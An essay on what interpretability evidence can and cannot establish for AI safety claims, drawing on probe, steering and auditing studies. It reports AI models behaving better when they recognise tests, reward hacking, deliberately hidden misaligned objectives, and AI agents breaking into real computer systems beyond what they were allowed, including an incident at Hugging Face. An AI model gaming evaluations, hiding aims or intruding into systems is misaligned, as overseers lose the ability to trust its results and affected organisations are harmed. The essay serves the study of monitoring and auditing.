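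Taken literally, this rule would block almost every claim, because nearly any algorithm fits nearly any network when alignment maps are unrestricted. Anyone who makes a safety claim therefore has to state which explanations they considered and how much error they allowed, since the strength of the claim depends on those limits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that explanations that fit equally well can differ arbitrarily on unseen data, and that researchers rarely validate the preferences they use to choose among them.

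How much this matters depends on whether safety researchers want to show that changing a component changes the behaviour, that an internal signal predicts the behaviour, that the model reached its answer in a particular way, or that the model has no hidden aim.

### Changing a component

In the two-node network, researchers can force A to 1 and see that the output changes. This rules out any explanation that predicts no change. The remaining explanations all agree on the result, so nobody has to choose among them.

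However, the claim doesn't establish that disabling A would stop the behaviour, or what A contributes to it. For example, the 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B passed the usual checks but didn't seem to carry any information about the question.

A narrow claim can still be useful. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts as a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted this direction from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

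The original score of 0% was therefore not a reliable measure of how the model would behave elsewhere. This is true however the model recognises tests, and whether it represents them in one way or several. Treating 8% as the true rate is riskier, because subtracting a direction can have side effects. Google DeepMind says a core difficulty is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test. Subtracting other directions of the same size would be one useful control.

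### Predicting behaviour from an internal signal

In the two-node network, the value of A matches the output on every ordinary input, whether the output depends on A, B or both. A monitor that reads A would therefore work under any of these explanations.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The company built probes that detect this signal while the model is running. The probes can work as a monitor as long as the signal and the behaviour occur together. But their accuracy doesn't show whether the model "knows" that it is cheating, because that depends on what the signal represents.

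Probes based on a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features mostly did not cope better with unfamiliar inputs than ordinary probes, contrary to the prediction of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs. SAEs also failed to beat the simple direction in the work on Sonnet 4.5. The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better with a dataset built for the purpose.

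Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers may do better because labels provide direct evidence about the concept.

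Probes have a uniqueness problem too. Suppose that in every training example of reward hacking, the model cheats by editing the file used to grade its work. A probe trained on these examples could detect either the cheating or just the editing, and it would be equally accurate on them either way. A probe for cheating and a probe for editing would give different results if a model legitimately repaired the file, or cheated without editing it.

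### Will the prediction hold for new inputs?

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a setting in which two mechanisms agree on all the training data. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules were compatible with the training data:

- Counting: accept a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
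- Nesting: accept it only if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from left to right.

Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". They disagree on "())(", which has two brackets of each kind, but whose third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened. The million training strings included no such cases. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training. But when tested on 1,000 strings like "())(", some models accepted nearly all of them, as the counting rule requires, while others rejected most of them.

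The researchers then tried to predict which rule each model would follow only from how it processed familiar strings. Some models had an attention head that distinguished positions where too many brackets had closed from all other positions, as one might expect in a model that tracks nesting. These models usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Internal evidence therefore helped to distinguish two mechanisms that behaviour on familiar strings could not distinguish. A similar pattern predicted the behaviour of 79 other models, which turned English statements into questions.

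A signal can be a good predictor even when the natural account of what it does is wrong. Here, the natural account is that these heads carry out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing all the heads to spread their attention evenly. Models with one type of nesting head then followed the rule less often on the new strings. But models with another type followed it more often, so those heads had been interfering with the rule, even though they predicted that a model would follow it. In the English models, disabling the relevant heads made almost no difference.

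The effect of changing a component also depended on the inputs. Spreading the attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on new ones. The correlation between the two effects across models was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits may compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones. Someone who tested only familiar strings could have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

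The researchers could make these predictions because they had hundreds of models, knew which rules to expect and could check the outcome. A developer predicting how one large model will behave in an unfamiliar situation usually has none of these advantages. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting failures to generalise a significant challenge for interpretability.

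### How did the model reach its decision?

Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations into why a model acted as it did in an incident often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time, or on what in the context drove its decisions. His examples include cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

The models had been told that they were in a simulation. A model might break in because it believes this, or because it suspects that the system is real and carries on anyway. The break-in could look the same in both cases, but better information about the surroundings might be enough to correct the first model, while the second needs different training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems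 were real. A conclusion of this kind needs evidence that rules out the other explanation, though monitoring can succeed without it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The autoencoders' descriptions of its activations sometimes suggested that the model took a situation to be a test, although its written output didn't mention this. In training transcripts from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, such descriptions suggested unspoken reasoning about how its answers would be graded.

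Nobody can check such descriptions directly against a model's beliefs, so the researchers checked whether the descriptions varied as expected. Suspicions of being tested appeared in the descriptions more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the tests were rewritten to be more realistic. They conclude that the method can identify a model's unexpressed awareness of being tested.

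Both results would also fit the simpler explanation that the descriptions respond to artificial-looking text, whether or not the model concludes anything from it. If the model behaves better whenever a situation looks artificial, its test results are too favourable under either explanation. But someone who reports that the model believed it was being tested has to rule out the simpler one.

Investigators may also have no evidence from inside the model. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not run the main model involved. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in their 91-page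 report.

### Ruling out a hidden aim

The claim that a model has no hidden aim is the hardest to support, because it covers everything in the model and every input the model might receive. One overlooked explanation in which the model has a hidden aim is enough to undermine it.

Suppose a model checks invoices. Its mechanism might pay an invoice only if it matches an order, or it might also pay any invoice from one particular supplier. If that supplier accounts for one invoice in 100,000, then 10,000 randomly chosen tests have only about a 10% chance of including one of its invoices. The components behind the exception might stay inactive in all the other tests, so a circuit without them would reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly on those tests.

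Something comparable happened in the bracket experiment. Some single-layer models accepted every new string that began with an opening bracket and rejected all others. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings, where it had no detectable effect. A crude rule about brackets isn't an aim, but it shows that a mechanism can go undetected in ordinary tests and still determine what a network does with new inputs.

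Internal evidence can sometimes reveal things about a model that its behaviour doesn't show. Developers use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. If the model then fails a test of that knowledge, it may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it but no longer produce it. Shone and Dunlap examined published models that had undergone unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

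Finding a hidden aim is also much easier than ruling one out. If an explanation suggests an aim, researchers can look for it in the model's behaviour or training data. They may waste time on a false lead, but they don't need to know that their explanation is the only one that fits.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested how well auditors could uncover a hidden, misaligned objective that one group had deliberately trained into a model. Four teams that did not know the objective investigated the model, using methods such as SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reported in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that several teams had succeeded and that some had used interpretability productively. Since the teams combined methods, their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

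In a later, more direct comparison, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to investigate the same model. Agents with access to a natural language autoencoder found the root cause of the model's misalignment more effectively than agents without one. Some succeeded without seeing the data that had caused the problem.

Experiments like these can also help with the harder claim, by showing how often an audit misses a hidden aim. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden aim. An audit that finds 75 of them and raises no false alarms will clear 925 models, of which 25, or 2.7%, still have one. If the audit finds only 25, it will clear 975 models, of which 75, or 7.7%, have one. But researchers can measure the detection rate only on models whose aims they know, usually because they put them there. Aims that arise by accident may be harder to find, which would make the real detection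 rate lower.

Researchers can also replace the claim with a more specific one. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions one would like to ask about a model, such as whether it has an objective it would not admit to. It proposes training an AI system to turn these questions into testable criteria and produce data that answers them. Researchers could then claim that a model passed a stated test for hidden objectives. This is weaker than claiming it has none, but evidence can support it.

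### How far do researchers want to rely on interpretability?

Amodei has the most ambitious hope, a "brain scan" for AI models that would be very likely to reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive or to seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use MRI, to diagnose a problem, treat it and scan again. In April 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would achieve this within five to ten years, and said Anthropic's goal was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

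A checkup of this kind needs a high detection rate, including for problems that nobody planted, but it doesn't need a unique explanation of the model. Amodei also hopes that looking inside models might let us block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and set limits on the errors a model could make. Claims to have done either would cover everything the model might do, so they would have to hold under every explanation that fits.

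A month later, in a personal post titled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argued that current research will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". He still considers interpretability worth the investment as one layer of defence, alongside others such as training a model to be more forthcoming and setting traps that might lead it to reveal its intentions. He objects to presenting interpretability as the one true path to detecting deception, a view he attributes partly to holding behavioural methods to a stricter standard than interpretability.

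On this position, explanations don't have to be unique, but the checks do have to fail in different cases. Two checks that each miss 20% of deceptive models will together miss 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same models. Two interpretability methods that both assume sparse features may well miss the same models, so combining one of them with a behavioural test could give more protection than using both.

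At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, partly because SAEs had persistent errors and networks tend to compensate for interventions. The team now regards reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work. It chooses tasks that have measurable outcomes and should be relevant to the safety of future AI, such as finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model, and it tries the simplest methods first.

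A method can succeed on such a task even if its explanation isn't the only one that fits, but that success may not carry over to the problem the task represents. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

The change of direction drew criticism. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that focusing on measurable impact within ten years steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind many important discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the scores will crowd out understanding, because only work that beats simple baselines will survive. This matters most for claims about how a model reached its answer, since a method can score well on prediction without showing that those claims are true.

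By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved away from trying to understand models completely. Lindsey says the team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and also studies how models think at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

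The team's two main safety applications need different kinds of evidence. Monitoring activations requires a signal that reliably predicts misbehaviour, and several incompatible explanations may fit that signal. Investigating the root cause of an incident requires enough evidence to reject explanations that point to a different cause. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese account of Lindsey's post, Anthropic doesn't yet consider methods that read a model's internals reliable enough to be the main safeguard, but already uses them to find problems that monitoring the model's outputs might miss.
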